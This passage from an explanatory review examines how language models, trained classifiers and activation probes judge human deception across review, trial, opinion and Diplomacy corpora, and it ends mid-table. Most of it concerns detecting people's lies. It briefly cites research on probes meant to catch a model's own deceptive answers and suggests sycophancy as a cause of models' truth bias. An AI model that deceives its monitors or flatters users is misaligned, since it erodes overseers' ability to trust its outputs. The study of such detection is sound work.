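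Wording affected some models much more than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 real reviews after the neutral question and 61 after the prompt that mentioned deception. GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to balanced until the prompt included the base rate, and then it called nearly four in five reviews deceptive, among both real and fake ones. GPT-4.1 barely changed. A user who asks "could this be a scam?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks "is this genuine?"

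Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have less truth bias than ordinary models, but the evidence for this is weak. In their three main pairs, the reasoning models judged an average of 59% of reviews truthful, and the ordinary models 71%. In the DeepSeek pair, however, the reasoning model R1 judged 79% truthful and V3 55%. The researchers also tested o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo outside the pairs, and including them reverses the result, with averages of 67% for reasoning models and 64% for the others. The evidence that reasoning models are more discerning is somewhat better. R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly had a higher d′ than their partners, though o3 and GPT-4.1 had about the same d′.

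### Prompted models against trained ones

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) compares prompted models with fine-tuned classifiers on three corpora: the hotel reviews, transcripts of the 121 trial clips, and transcripts of the MU3D videos, in which people talk about someone they like or dislike. The prompt told each model that it was an expert judge of deception, and few-shot prompts also included two to ten labelled examples. RoBERTa, the first fine-tuned classifier in the table, is a small language model from 2019. The other models date from 2024. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

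| | Hotel reviews | Trial clips | MU3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 58.5 | 67.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 74.5 | 79.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemma 2 (9B), few-shot | 64.8 | 71.7 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), few-shot | 62.9 | 71.7 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 88.1 | 76.3 | 67.9 |
| Gemma 2 (9B), fine-tuned | 90.3 | 75.2 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), fine-tuned | 92.3 | 69.6 | 57.7 |

The few-shot figures slightly overstate how well the prompted models perform, because the researchers report the best result from several ways of choosing examples and several numbers of examples. Fine-tuned classifiers still did much better on hotel reviews and MU3D. GPT-4o did best on the trial clips, but it classified only four more clips correctly than RoBERTa. These results fit *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, which found slightly lower accuracy for large language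 models. Its literature search ended in March 2025, shortly before o3 and GPT-4.1 came out.

The examples may have helped for reasons that have little to do with recognising lies. On the hotel reviews, GPT-4o scored 68.4% with randomly chosen examples and 74.5% with the labelled reviews most similar to the one it was judging. For a fake review, about seven of the ten most similar reviews were also fake, so a model could gain just by repeating the most common label among its examples. On the trial clips and MU3D, the most similar examples had the right label only about half the time, and GPT-4o gained nothing from any such imbalance.

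Miah and colleagues also tested the models on reviews whose truthful and deceptive writers came from the same source. All were smartphone owners recruited through a single research website. The fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 scored 73% to 74% on these reviews, down from 90% to 92% on the hotel reviews. GPT-4o scored 64% with or without examples, so the fine-tuned models' lead over it shrank from about 18 points to about nine. The two sets of reviews also differ in subject and size, but such a large drop suggests that the fine-tuned models' scores on the hotel reviews depended heavily on the real and fake reviews coming from different sources.

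*Semantics of Subterfuge* (Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb, 2026) makes a similar comparison with an emphasis on legal texts. It appeared in July 2026, but its strongest prompted model is again GPT-4o. It reports F1 scores instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision with the share of a class that the judge finds. The paper averages F1 over truths and lies, so when there are equal numbers of each, the result is usually close to accuracy unless a model gives nearly every statement the same verdict.

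| Best F1 | Fine-tuned classifiers | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial clips (US) | 77.8 | 41.6 | 84.6 |
| Courtroom testimony (Italy) | 72.0 | 40.5 | 66.2 |
| Hotel reviews | 92.5 | 59.6 | 72.1 |
| Opinions | 69.7 | 54.0 | 62.5 |
| Book reviews | 100.0 | 55.9 | 91.9 |

(The benchmark's other two datasets label news claims as true or false, which is fact-checking rather than deception detection.)

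The high score of 84.6 for prompting on trial clips is uncertain because it comes from a test set of about 13 clips, where one more mistake would have lowered it by nearly eight points. When the researchers rotated the test set through the whole corpus, GPT-4o scored 78.1 with four examples, close to Miah and colleagues' result, and the best fine-tuned classifier fell to 62.9. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 53.6, compared with 67.6 on the same clips in Miah and colleagues' test. The 14-point gap apparently came from differences in the two teams' prompts and procedures.

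The perfect scores on book reviews come from a flaw in the corpus. Its real and fake reviews are about different books, so "thriller" appears only in fakes and "Stephen" only in real reviews. Samaradiwakara and colleagues recognise this for the fine-tuned classifiers, but it probably also explains GPT-4o's jump from 55.9 to 91.9 when it was shown four examples. These were always two real reviews and two fakes, chosen partly for their similarity to the review being judged. If a similar fake was about the same book, the model could infer the answer from the title. This suggests that four examples can be enough for a prompted model to exploit an obvious flaw, although Miah and colleagues argue that prompted models can't easily exploit a corpus's flaws because they see so few examples.

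### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a model to reason before answering, known as chain of thought, only occasionally improved its judgments of deception, though it helps a great deal in mathematics. Miah and colleagues had Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 give their reasons either before or after the verdict, with examples in both cases. Reasoning first lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons. On the trial clips, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 58.1% and Gemma 2's from 68.2% to 58.7%. Only Gemma 2's accuracy on hotel reviews rose, by two points.

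Samaradiwakara and colleagues found that asking models to reason first had larger effects, in both directions. With four examples, GPT-4o's F1 on hotel reviews fell from 72.1 to 46.0 when it reasoned first. Without examples, Gemma 2's rose from 53.0 to 63.3 on the same reviews. The researchers suggest that detecting deception depends more on recognising patterns than on step-by-step inference, which is plausible because a short hotel review seldom contains a contradiction to reason about. These tests don't settle whether reasoning helps newer models such as o3, which were trained extensively to reason, because GPT-4o and the others were following an instruction to do so.

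The models' explanations cite cues similar to those in psychologists' theories. They treat specific detail as a sign of truth, and vagueness and hesitation as signs of lying. Miah and colleagues examined 86 hotel reviews for which Llama 3.1 had mentioned specificity. It had labeled 67 of them deceptive, citing a lack of detail, but 13 of those were real. It had accepted the other 19 as real, citing their detail, but seven of those were fake.

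Vagueness was a fairly good guide in the trial clips, where Llama 3.1 called 14 deceptive for being vague and was right about 11. It was a poor guide to the informal speech in MU3D, where the model cited vagueness for 16 statements, judged them all deceptive and was wrong about 11. One speaker, describing someone who had got friends into trouble, said that they had stopped spending time with him because of "that whole reason" and never explained what it was. People often talk like this when they are being honest. The model wrote these explanations after it had answered, so they are only a rough guide to what drove its verdicts.

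### Reading a model's activations

A model's answer is not the only thing that can be used to classify a text. As a language model reads, it represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, and each of its layers revises the list. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes them as input and ignores whatever the model would have answered. The usual kind is a logistic regression:

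P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations for a text, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Researchers choose w and b to fit a set of labelled truths and lies, without changing the language model.

Earlier research used probes to separate true factual statements from false ones. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports that these probes sometimes disagreed with the models' answers and tended to be more accurate. In August 2026, the pseudonymous blogger Philosophy bear applied probes to human lies in *Lie detection and language models*, using the MU3D transcripts and Ministral-3-8B, a small model from December 2025 trained only to predict the next word.

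The blogger ran each transcript through the model and averaged the middle layer's activations over all the words, which gave 4,096 numbers per statement. The blogger trained one probe to classify statements in which speakers claimed to like someone, and another to classify claims of dislike. Each probe was trained on seven eighths of the speakers and tested on the remaining eighth, in rotation until every speaker had been tested. Together the probes classified 238 of 318 statements correctly (74.8%), while people who had watched the videos were right 51.8% of the time. The probes wrongly flagged about one in four truthful statements as deceptive.

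A second test was to pick out the lie when given a truth and a lie by the same speaker. Each pair consisted of either two claims to like someone or two claims to dislike someone. The probe got 139 of 159 pairs right (87.4%). GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading reasoning model in 2026, got 110 right (69.2%) when the blogger asked it directly.

Choosing between two statements is easier than judging one. In signal detection theory, an unbiased judge gets a fraction Φ(d′/2) of single statements right and Φ(d′/√2) of pairs, where Φ is the bell-curve function from the previous section. By this formula, GPT-5.6 Sol's 69% on pairs corresponds to about 64% on single statements. The real figure may be lower, because the formula doesn't account for the benefit of comparing two statements by the same person. That benefit is probably why the probe scored 87% on pairs, when the formula predicts 83% from its single-statement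 score.

A score of around 60% to 64% would still be higher than GPT-4o's 55.7% on MU3D. It would also be higher than the best result in another paper. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 57.7% for gemini-1.5-flash on feelings about friends, its best result in 12 studies. This suggests that prompted models have improved, but a single test on 159 pairs is weak evidence for a trend.

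Much of the probe's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol probably comes from training on the corpus. The probe was trained on more than a hundred labelled statements of the same kind, and GPT-5.6 Sol was not. A classifier that only counted words, trained on the same labelled statements, got 76.7% of the pairs right and so also beat GPT-5.6 Sol. The activations did add something, since the probe beat the word counts by about 11 points on pairs and by seven or eight on single statements. But the probe read the activations of a different model, so the gap does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol represented the right answer internally and failed to give it.

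### What the MU3D probe detects

Philosophy bear doesn't think the probe detects lying. Each MU3D speaker chose one person they liked and one they disliked, then told the truth and lied about both.

| | Speaker likes the person | Speaker dislikes the person |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to like them | Truth | Lie |
| Claims to dislike them | Lie | Truth |

Anyone who could sense how the speaker really felt could fill in this table without knowing anything about deception, because the lies in the first row hide dislike and those in the second hide affection. From truth to lie, the activations should shift in the same direction in both rows if the probes detect lying itself, and in opposite directions if they detect feelings. The blogger found that the two directions were unrelated or slightly opposed, which counts against a general signal of lying. This doesn't fully confirm that the probes detect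 feelings, since the directions should then be clearly opposite, although training the probes on so few statements would blur the pattern.

*Truth is Universal* found that, in the models it examined, true and false factual statements separated along a different direction when the sentences were affirmative than when they were negated, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* tried to catch a model's own deceptive answers and found signs that its probe was partly detecting text about the subject of deception.

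A third MU3D test supports the feelings explanation more directly. To judge a speaker's two claims of liking, the blogger also used the same speaker's two claims of dislike, labelled as lie and truth, and vice versa. The difference between lie and truth in the labelled pair was the opposite of that in the pair being judged, as the feelings explanation predicts, and accuracy rose to 149 of 158 pairs (94.3%).

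A model could also get that result by recognising the person from details in both statements, since a speaker's false claim of dislike is about the same person as their true claim of liking. The blogger tried using the activations to match statements about the same person and did no better than chance, getting 21 of 79 right where guessing would give about 26. The blogger still treats the 94% as provisional.

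These results come from one blog analysis of 80 speakers, using an untuned probe. They also depend on a narrow task, in which every statement is about feelings towards a person and there is little else to mislead a classifier. The blogger's word-counting classifier was right about 67% of single MU3D statements but only 55% of the statements in Loconte's corpus of embedded lies. A probe trained on MU3D would have no obvious use on an alibi or an insurance claim, where the lie is about what happened.

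### Whether models had already seen the tests

A language model may do well on a public corpus because it read the corpus during training. The hotel reviews have been public since 2011. Barkett and colleagues accept that their eight models had probably seen them, but they argue that any effect would be too small to measure. They did not test this. Researchers could do so by giving a model the first half of a review and checking whether it can reproduce the second half, or by comparing its accuracy on old reviews with its accuracy on reviews written after its training ended.

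The scores rule out the worst case, that the models had memorised the labels. A model that had done so would be right nearly every time, but most of the eight models scored between 50% and 67%. GPT-4o without examples also did worse on the old hotel reviews (58.5%) than on the newer smartphone reviews (64.2%), although both sets were public before its release.

A model might benefit from having been trained on the reviews even if it memorised no labels. The real hotel reviews came from popular travel websites, so they could appear many times in the training data, while the fakes were written for research and would mostly appear in copies of the corpus. If a model is more likely to label familiar text as genuine, it would score above chance on these reviews, but that advantage wouldn't carry over to new ones.

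A different risk with the trial clips, whose labels come from verdicts in public trials, is that a model could recognise a case from names in the transcript and use a verdict it saw in training. This is unlikely to explain most of the result. If it did, GPT-4o should have done better without examples than the small Gemma 2, because it has much broader knowledge, but both were right about 68% of the time.

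Models are less likely to have seen the MU3D transcripts in training, because researchers have to sign an agreement to get them. GPT-4o scored closest to chance on MU3D. Prior exposure may have raised its scores on the other corpora, but people find MU3D hard too, so the low score may only reflect the difficulty of the statements. The restricted access also makes prior exposure a less likely explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's 69% on MU3D pairs than for a similar score on the hotel reviews.

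## Why models believe liars and accuse sincere people

Changing the wording can shift a model from tending to judge texts honest to tending to judge them deceptive, so something besides signs of lying must affect its verdicts. To identify it, researchers need texts whose honesty doesn't depend on their source or on whether their claims are correct. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, by Aswathy Velutharambath, Kai Sassenberg and Roman Klinger, analyses the three DeFaBel corpora, which are an attempt to provide such texts.

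### Arguments that writers may not believe

DeFaBel labels a text as deceptive if its writer doesn't believe what it argues, whether or not the argument is correct. One of the topics is what camels store in their humps, which is fat. A writer who believes the answer is water would be sincere when arguing for water and deceptive when arguing for fat.

| | Writer believes the claim | Writer doesn't believe it |
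|---|---|---|
| "Humps store fat" (correct) | Sincere and correct | Deceptive but correct |
| "Humps store water" (wrong) | Sincere but mistaken | Deceptive and wrong |

In *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, Velutharambath, Wuehrl and Klinger (2024) introduced the first corpus, which has 1,031 German texts. They took 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, asked people how far they believed the possible answers, and kept the 30 questions that divided opinion most. Other participants then received instructions such as "Convince me that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion", regardless of what they believed. These participants reported their beliefs afterwards, and 643 of the texts argued for something the writer didn't believe.

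People who argue for a claim sometimes come to believe it, so a writer who was lying at the start may report a sincere belief when asked afterwards. For the other two corpora, one German and one English, the researchers therefore established what participants believed before they wrote. Each participant saw ten statements in five opposing pairs, picked the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and explained it. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said that the texts would appear in a public forum. This produced 968 German and 804 English texts, half of them deceptive.

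In these two corpora, the same person writes the truth and the lie, on the same subject and for the same reward. The choice of divisive questions also matters, because if nearly everyone had known about camel humps, a judge could have scored well by accepting every correct claim and rejecting every wrong one.

### Cues and trained classifiers

The researchers measured dozens of verbal cues, including text length, pronouns, emotion words and the sensory detail that reality monitoring predicts. None correlated significantly with deception in any of the three corpora. The largest correlation in each corpus, positive or negative, was 0.09. A cue of that strength would let a judge classify about 54% of texts correctly. In the opinion corpus by Capuozzo and colleagues, the use of "I" correlated at 0.30 with honesty, which would let a judge classify about 62% correctly.

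The lack of significant results is partly due to sample size. Because so many cues were tested, a correlation in the English corpus had to reach roughly 0.12 to be significant. Open Domain is a much larger collection, in which people wrote seven true and seven false sentences on any subject. A correlation of 0.04 was enough there, so cues were significant more often even though they were hardly stronger.

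Classifiers did no better on DeFaBel. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on texts about topics absent from the classifiers' training data. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered a prompt without further training.

| Corpus | Best classifier using verbal cues | Fine-tuned classifier | Mistral-7B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFaBel, English | 53 | 53 | 51 |
| DeFaBel, second German corpus | 53 | 55 | 46 |
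| Opinions (Capuozzo and colleagues) | 74 | 78 | 62 |
| Opinions (an older, smaller corpus) | 66 | 62 | 49 |
| Plans (Kleinberg and Verschuere) | 63 | 70 | 57 |
| Single sentences (Open Domain) | 58 | 72 | 71 |

The English DeFaBel figures come from only 150 texts, so each could be off by eight points. Cross-validation on the other 654 texts gives a more precise estimate, with the trained classifiers scoring 48% to 52%. These methods are therefore unlikely to be much more than 56% accurate. A shortage of training examples doesn't explain the low accuracy, because the fine-tuned classifier reached 70% in cross-validation on the older opinion corpus with only 800 training texts.

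### Reasoning moves the threshold

The simplest prompt in the study told models that an author could hold false beliefs, and that intention therefore mattered more than factual accuracy. With this prompt, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 14B and GPT-4o-mini accepted between 81% and 99% of the sincere arguments among the 654 English texts, but caught only 2% to 23% of the deceptive ones. Other researchers found the same truth bias with hotel reviews.

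The researchers tried a longer prompt that listed possible signs of deception, such as vagueness, over-justification and unnatural certainty. They ran it with and without chain of thought, and added two larger models. Each cell gives the percentage of truthful texts and of lies judged correctly among the 150 held-out English texts, with overall percentage accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Verdict first | Reasoning first |
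|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 86 / 10 (48) | 10 / 86 (47) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 / 19 (52) | 45 / 57 (51) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71 / 23 (47) | 57 / 41 (49) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 / 12 (52) | 84 / 16 (50) |
| GPT-4o | 89 / 12 (51) | 92 / 17 (55) |

Mistral-7B judged nearly every text truthful without reasoning and nearly every text deceptive with it. Its d′ was about −0.2 in both conditions, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few texts. Reasoning lowered the model's threshold for calling a text deceptive but did not improve its ability to tell lies from truths.

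The other small models shifted the same way but less, and GPT-4o-mini still accepted more than half of the texts. The effect also varied with the kind of text. On statements about plans, GPT-4o-mini accepted 94% of truths and caught 6% of lies even when it reasoned first.

The instruction may explain much of this. Models were told to "first analyse the text for deception cues", and persuasive arguments usually contain some certainty and some over-justification. A model that has just listed these features as suspicious is more likely to conclude that the text is deceptive. None of the study's prompts asked for signs of honesty first, so we can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of looking for signs of deception.

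Larger models were steadier but not clearly more accurate. When both were given four randomly chosen examples from the opinions by Capuozzo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B classified 80% of the texts correctly and Llama 3.3 70B only 57%, mainly because the larger model caught 16% of the lies, compared with 68% for the smaller one. The two models belong to different releases, so size may not be the only cause. All the prompted models are from around 2024, and none was trained to reason at length as o3 was, so these results are weak evidence about the newest systems.

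A biased model can score well without being good at detecting deception. On the first German corpus, a prompt with examples and chain of thought led Mistral-7B to call every text deceptive. Its F1 of 0.73 was the highest that any prompt achieved on DeFaBel, but the researchers recognise it as an artefact.

### Correct facts and a sincere tone pass for honesty

The models gave a short reason with each verdict. The researchers took the reasons Mistral-7B gave for its wrong verdicts under the simplest prompt, used software to group those with similar meanings, and named the groups by hand.

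The model's reasons for judging deceptive statements truthful varied with the subject. It accepted 792 deceptive statements about plans, citing an honest tone for 572 and consistency and coherence for 148. Of 593 deceptive opinions, it accepted 217 because they seemed to express personal beliefs or values, and another 117 because they expressed emotion. A competent liar can supply all of these qualities. For the English DeFaBel texts, the model's reasons also included factual accuracy and agreement with common knowledge.

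When Mistral-7B accused sincere people of deception, it was usually, in effect, checking their facts instead of judging their honesty. It wrongly labeled 72 sincere English DeFaBel arguments deceptive, 58 of them for misinformation or for misrepresenting facts or science, even though the prompt stated that an honest author could be mistaken.

Mistral-7B wasn't a dependable fact-checker either. The researchers print four arguments about camels, one for each cell of the first table, and the model judged all four truthful. It called the sincere but mistaken writer's account of how humps store water accurate. The deceptive writer made the same false claim and added that many people wrongly believe the humps contain fat, which the model treated as a helpful correction. A confident tone seems to have been enough for the model to accept a false claim as fact.

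For 69 of the 315 English lies that the model missed, the researchers classed the reason as "Misunderstanding or Misrepresentation". That name suggests that the model sometimes noticed a false claim but excused it as an honest mistake, as the prompt allowed, even though the writer knew it was false.

These reasons are only a rough guide to what drove the verdicts, and they come from one small model. The kinds of lies GPT-4o-mini caught are stronger evidence. With the simplest prompt and the larger portion of each corpus, it caught 29% of the single-sentence lies in Open Domain while flagging only 2% of the truths. It caught 10% of the lies about opinions and almost none of those about plans. A false sentence about the world may contradict facts in the model's training data, but an invented trip to the swimming pool does not. Prompted models also did well on Open Domain even though its verbal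 cues were weak, with Llama 3.3 70B reaching 76% when given similar examples. Mistral-7B fits this pattern less well, since it caught 59% of the opinion lies in the same comparison.

Judging honesty by whether a statement is true can work when the speaker must know the facts. For example, if a seller must know that a car has been in a crash, a false statement about the crash is good evidence of lying. The method fails when the speaker could be sincerely wrong. It also fails with palters, which are true statements meant to mislead.

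Velutharambath and colleagues think that training models to be helpful makes them poor at questioning an author's intentions. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* offers a related explanation, sycophancy, for why o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 accepted most lies as well as most truths. But sycophancy usually means telling users what they want to hear, and the writer of a hotel review isn't the user. Testing the same model before and after its training as an assistant would show whether that training is responsible. Even if it is, a general tendency to please would not explain why another model accused most of the honest people it judged.

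### Suspicion in interrogations

Markowitz and Levine tested Google's gemini-1.5-flash in 12 studies. The model judged recordings of people, not text alone. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that the recordings were video with sound or sound only, and that there were more than 19,000 simulated judges. Some speakers talked about friends, and others answered an interrogator's questions about whether they had cheated in a game.

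In short interrogations, its lie accuracy of 85.8% and truth accuracy of 19.5% (a false-alarm rate of 80.5%) give

d′ = z(0.858) − z(0.805) = 1.07 − 0.86 = 0.21

People average 0.24, so the model was about as poor as they are at telling liars from honest speakers, but its threshold was different. A common measure of the threshold is c, the negative of the average of z(hit rate) and z(false-alarm rate). It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the two bell curves, positive when the judge leans towards belief, and negative when the judge leans towards accusation.

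| | Truth accuracy | Lie accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 61% | 47% | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemini, short interrogations | 20% | 86% | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Gemini, feelings about friends | 79% | 36% | 0.5 | +0.6 |

The last row is calculated from the 57.7% accuracy and 71.7% truth bias that Markowitz and Levine report for the friends study, assuming half the statements were lies. The model's threshold moved by about one and a half standard deviations between the two settings, while its ability to tell lies from truths changed much less.

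Models most likely accuse sincere people in interrogations because an interrogation looks like a situation where people lie. The preprint of the paper, also by Markowitz and Levine, describes a strong "guilt bias" when people deny wrongdoing. Honest players and cheats both deny cheating, so a judge that treats denials as suspicious will accuse both.

Context makes people suspicious too. In an experiment with statements about sexual harassment, *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* found that most people given no other information judged all the statements truthful, while those told of a possible motive to lie believed them less. But people still believed a statement despite the motive if it had many of the features that assessors associate with real memories. Gemini's 20% truth accuracy suggests that honest players could say little to convince it.

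Cohen's *Can AI detect when a person is lying* describes how researchers assigned the model roles such as federal investigator and first-year student. The roles changed how often it believed people but did not meaningfully improve its accuracy. Background information made it more trusting in some studies and more suspicious in others.

Gemini did worst on interviews that people judge fairly well. Its accuracy on them was below chance, which means that with equal numbers of liars and honest people, it accused the honest people more often. Cohen reports 42.7% accuracy for longer interviews, which averaged a little over two minutes. At a realistic base rate, accuracy fell to 15.9%. Since few of the interviewees were lying, nearly all of the errors must have been false accusations. If one interviewee in ten had lied, for example, the model would have accused at least 82% of the honest ones.

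Gemini 1.5 Flash is old and may have reacted to faces or voices as well as words, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would judge a transcript. The experiments do show that a model can change from trusting to accusing when the setting changes, while its overall accuracy changes little. On an even mix of truths and lies, that accuracy would be about 53% in the short interrogations and 58% on friends. A company that tested a detector on customer reviews could miss this problem and discover it only when using the same detector on disputed insurance claims.

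### Who is wrongly accused

In the experiments so far, Gemini accused sincere people when they denied wrongdoing, and Mistral-7B accused them when it had to list signs of deception first. When Mistral-7B flagged sincere people's arguments as deceptive, it tended to cite factual errors. These mistakes could affect anyone. The evidence on whether models also accuse some groups more than others is mostly indirect.

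*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* cites interview research by Dando and colleagues, who found that speaking a second language takes extra mental effort and can make truthful accounts simpler and less detailed, which are supposed to be signs of lying. Miah and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 often cited a lack of detail when it called real hotel reviews fake. Together, these findings suggest that a sincere reviewer with limited English would run a higher risk of a false accusation, but this is an inference from separate studies, neither of which measured how often a model flags second-language writers. DeFaBel can't be used to measure this either, because its participants had to be fluent, and the German ones had to be native speakers.

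Culture could have a similar effect. The DeFaBel study reviews research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less often than truth-tellers, while liars from collectivist cultures used it more. Speakers from cultures that leave more unsaid also give less explicit detail when telling the truth. A classifier trained on American lies could therefore misread sincere people from elsewhere. Earlier work by Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea supports part of this, since classifiers did better on the culture they were trained on than on another. But that drop in accuracy could mean more missed lies, more false accusations or both.

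In the DeFaBel results, chain-of-thought prompts often led to many more false accusations in German than in English. Most of the difference seems to come from the first German corpus. With random examples and chain of thought, GPT-4o-mini flagged 68% of the sincere texts there as deceptive, compared with 47% in the second German corpus and 44% in the English one. The researchers collected the last two corpora the same way, and the rates were nearly equal, so the collection method probably mattered more than the language.

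The closest evidence on how models treat people with unusual but true stories comes from Open Domain, where Mistral-7B wrongly flagged 851 of 3,584 true sentences, or 24%. It flagged 428 of them as misrepresenting facts or science and 236 as contradictory or illogical. Some of these were presumably true statements that merely sounded wrong, but the counts don't show how many, or whether the model flagged odd truths more often than ordinary ones.

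In an example from the DeFaBel study, someone writes that the Colosseum is an ancient amphitheatre and that their family owns a secret underground passage leading to it. The researchers call the second claim "likely fabricated", and most readers would agree. But someone whose family did own such a passage would write the same sentence. A judge who sees only the text has to rely on how common such passages are, and will be wrong about the rare person who has one.

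An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. If a minority group writes a tenth of the sincere texts, a detector that flags 3% of all sincere texts could be flagging 21% of that group's and 1% of everyone else's. To find out, researchers need to collect sincere texts from each group and measure each group's false-positive rate separately. The danger to second-language writers and other minorities is a good reason to test a given model, but its size is unknown until researchers have those figures.

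### Whether text holds a general signal of lying

The DeFaBel results raise the possibility that writing contains no general trace of deception. The opposing view, the Undeutsch hypothesis, is that deceptive accounts differ from truthful ones in form and content. Loconte and colleagues give this hypothesis as the starting point for research on verbal lie detection.

The strongest evidence for a signal comes from opinions. The fine-tuned classifier in the DeFaBel study reached 78% on the corpus by Capuozzo and colleagues when the test topics were new to it, so familiar topics can't explain the result. FLAN-T5 had reached 83% on the same corpus when the writers were new to it, which rules out familiar writing styles. In both this corpus and the older opinion corpus, people defending their real view wrote more and said "I" more often. Separate teams collected the two corpora, so the shared pattern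 is probably not purely an accident.

These similarities don't extend to other kinds of text. For example, LIWC's "authenticity" score was higher for sincere opinions than for deceptive ones, but in the Open Domain dataset it was slightly higher for deceptive sentences. FLAN-T5's accuracy on opinions fell to about 50% when it had been trained on memories and plans. Particular kinds of lying seem to have patterns, but no pattern seems to cover them all.

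Even the difference in length between sincere and deceptive opinions may have more to do with effort than with deception. People have more to say for a view they hold, and someone told to argue the other side may stop after a few sentences. DeFaBel's writers expected a bonus for being convincing whichever side they argued, and the difference in length nearly disappeared. If effort is the explanation, a classifier trained on the opinion corpora catches liars who make little effort and will miss those who try hard to be believed. This remains a guess, because DeFaBel also replaced moral opinions with factual claims. Paying people to argue persuasively on both sides of abortion or cannabis would show whether the bonus or the change of topic made the difference.

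DeFaBel has limits as evidence against a general signal. Its writers had little to lose, and the researchers suggest that a liar and a debater may use the same language. Lies told in fear of prison could be different. Some participants may also have used chatbots to write their arguments. The researchers removed the chatbot-written texts they could identify, but any that remained would make sincere and deceptive texts look more alike. The study is strong evidence that existing methods can't detect deception in short, persuasive, low-stakes arguments, but weaker evidence about confessions, alibis or long conversations.

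A judge can also detect a lie from the content of a text, even when its style carries no general signal of deception. Levine argues that careful thought improves accuracy when the content of a message is diagnostic, such as when a claim conflicts with a fact the judge can check. For example, a suspect giving an alibi might mention a train that wasn't running that day. That clue wouldn't help in judging other alibis, and a model could use it only if it had the timetable.

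## Lies in games, negotiation and conversation

A conversation can supply evidence that an isolated statement lacks. A judge can compare what a speaker says now with what they said earlier, see how they answer a direct question, and consider what they would gain from being believed. Some lies benefit the liar only later. In a war game, for example, a player may promise to support an ally, wait for the ally's army to march away, and then attack. The promise may read exactly like a sincere one until the attack.

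Researchers seldom know for certain who lied in a real negotiation, so many study games. In Mafia and similar games, some players have a secret role that requires them to deceive the rest, and researchers use that role as the label. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (2018), by Bob de Ruiter and George Kachergis, collects more than 700 such games from an internet forum. In negotiation games, researchers can also compare what players promise with what they do, or ask players to mark their own lies.

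### Diplomacy players who mark their own lies

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a country, negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time, so nobody can enforce a promise. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues collected 17,289 messages from 12 games. Senders recorded whether each message was a lie, and receivers recorded whether they believed it. Senders marked 842 messages (4.9%) as lies.

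Someone who believed every message would be right 95% of the time and catch no lies. Peskov and colleagues' best model used the preceding messages and the balance of power between the two players. It predicted lies nearly as well as the receivers did, but neither did well. When Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues retested a model of this kind on 1,000 of the messages (*Should I Trust You?*, 2025), it caught 17% of the lies.

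Later classifiers have improved only a little. *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports a new best macro F1 of 0.60 on the corpus. This measure averages the F1 scores for truths and lies, and labelling every message truthful would already score 0.49. Given how rare lies are in the corpus, a score of 0.60 implies an F1 of only about 0.2 to 0.35 on lies.

Their classifier treats the marked lies as certain and all other messages as an unlabelled mixture. This is sensible because some of the "truthful" labels are doubtful. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes an exchange in which Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed, marked its answer as truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. France may have mislabelled a lie, or it may have meant what it said and changed its mind. A broken promise is deceptive only if the sender already expected to break it,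 and France's later move doesn't show what it expected when it agreed.

### Checking an offer against the board

Wongkamjan and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B to judge these messages. The prompt included a summary of the board and the sender's moves as predicted by CICERO, an AI system that plays Diplomacy about as well as people do. The model flagged 45.5% of all messages as deceptive. The extra context gave it more reasons to accuse honest players, because it tended to treat any difference between an offer and CICERO's prediction as a contradiction, although a player usually has several reasonable moves.

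The researchers then built CTRL-D, a classifier that uses CICERO to estimate whether an offer is too good to be true. Suppose Austria asks Italy to play the moves p and promises to play q in return. Without the offer, Italy would play a. If Austria breaks its promise, it will play b. Let I(x, y) and A(x, y) be the future rewards that CICERO expects for Italy and Austria when Italy plays x and Austria plays y. The classifier calculates three quantities:

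bait = I(p, q) − I(a, q)

switch = I(p, q) − I(p, b)

edge = A(p, b) − A(a, b)

The bait is what Italy gains by cooperating if Austria keeps its word. If Austria breaks its word, the switch is what Italy loses by cooperating, and the edge is what Austria gains from Italy's cooperation. A small neural network combines these three numbers with a numerical representation of the message's text.

The test set of 1,000 messages contained 80 lies. The counts below follow from the published rates.

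| Method | Lies caught (of 80) | Truthful messages flagged (of 920) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
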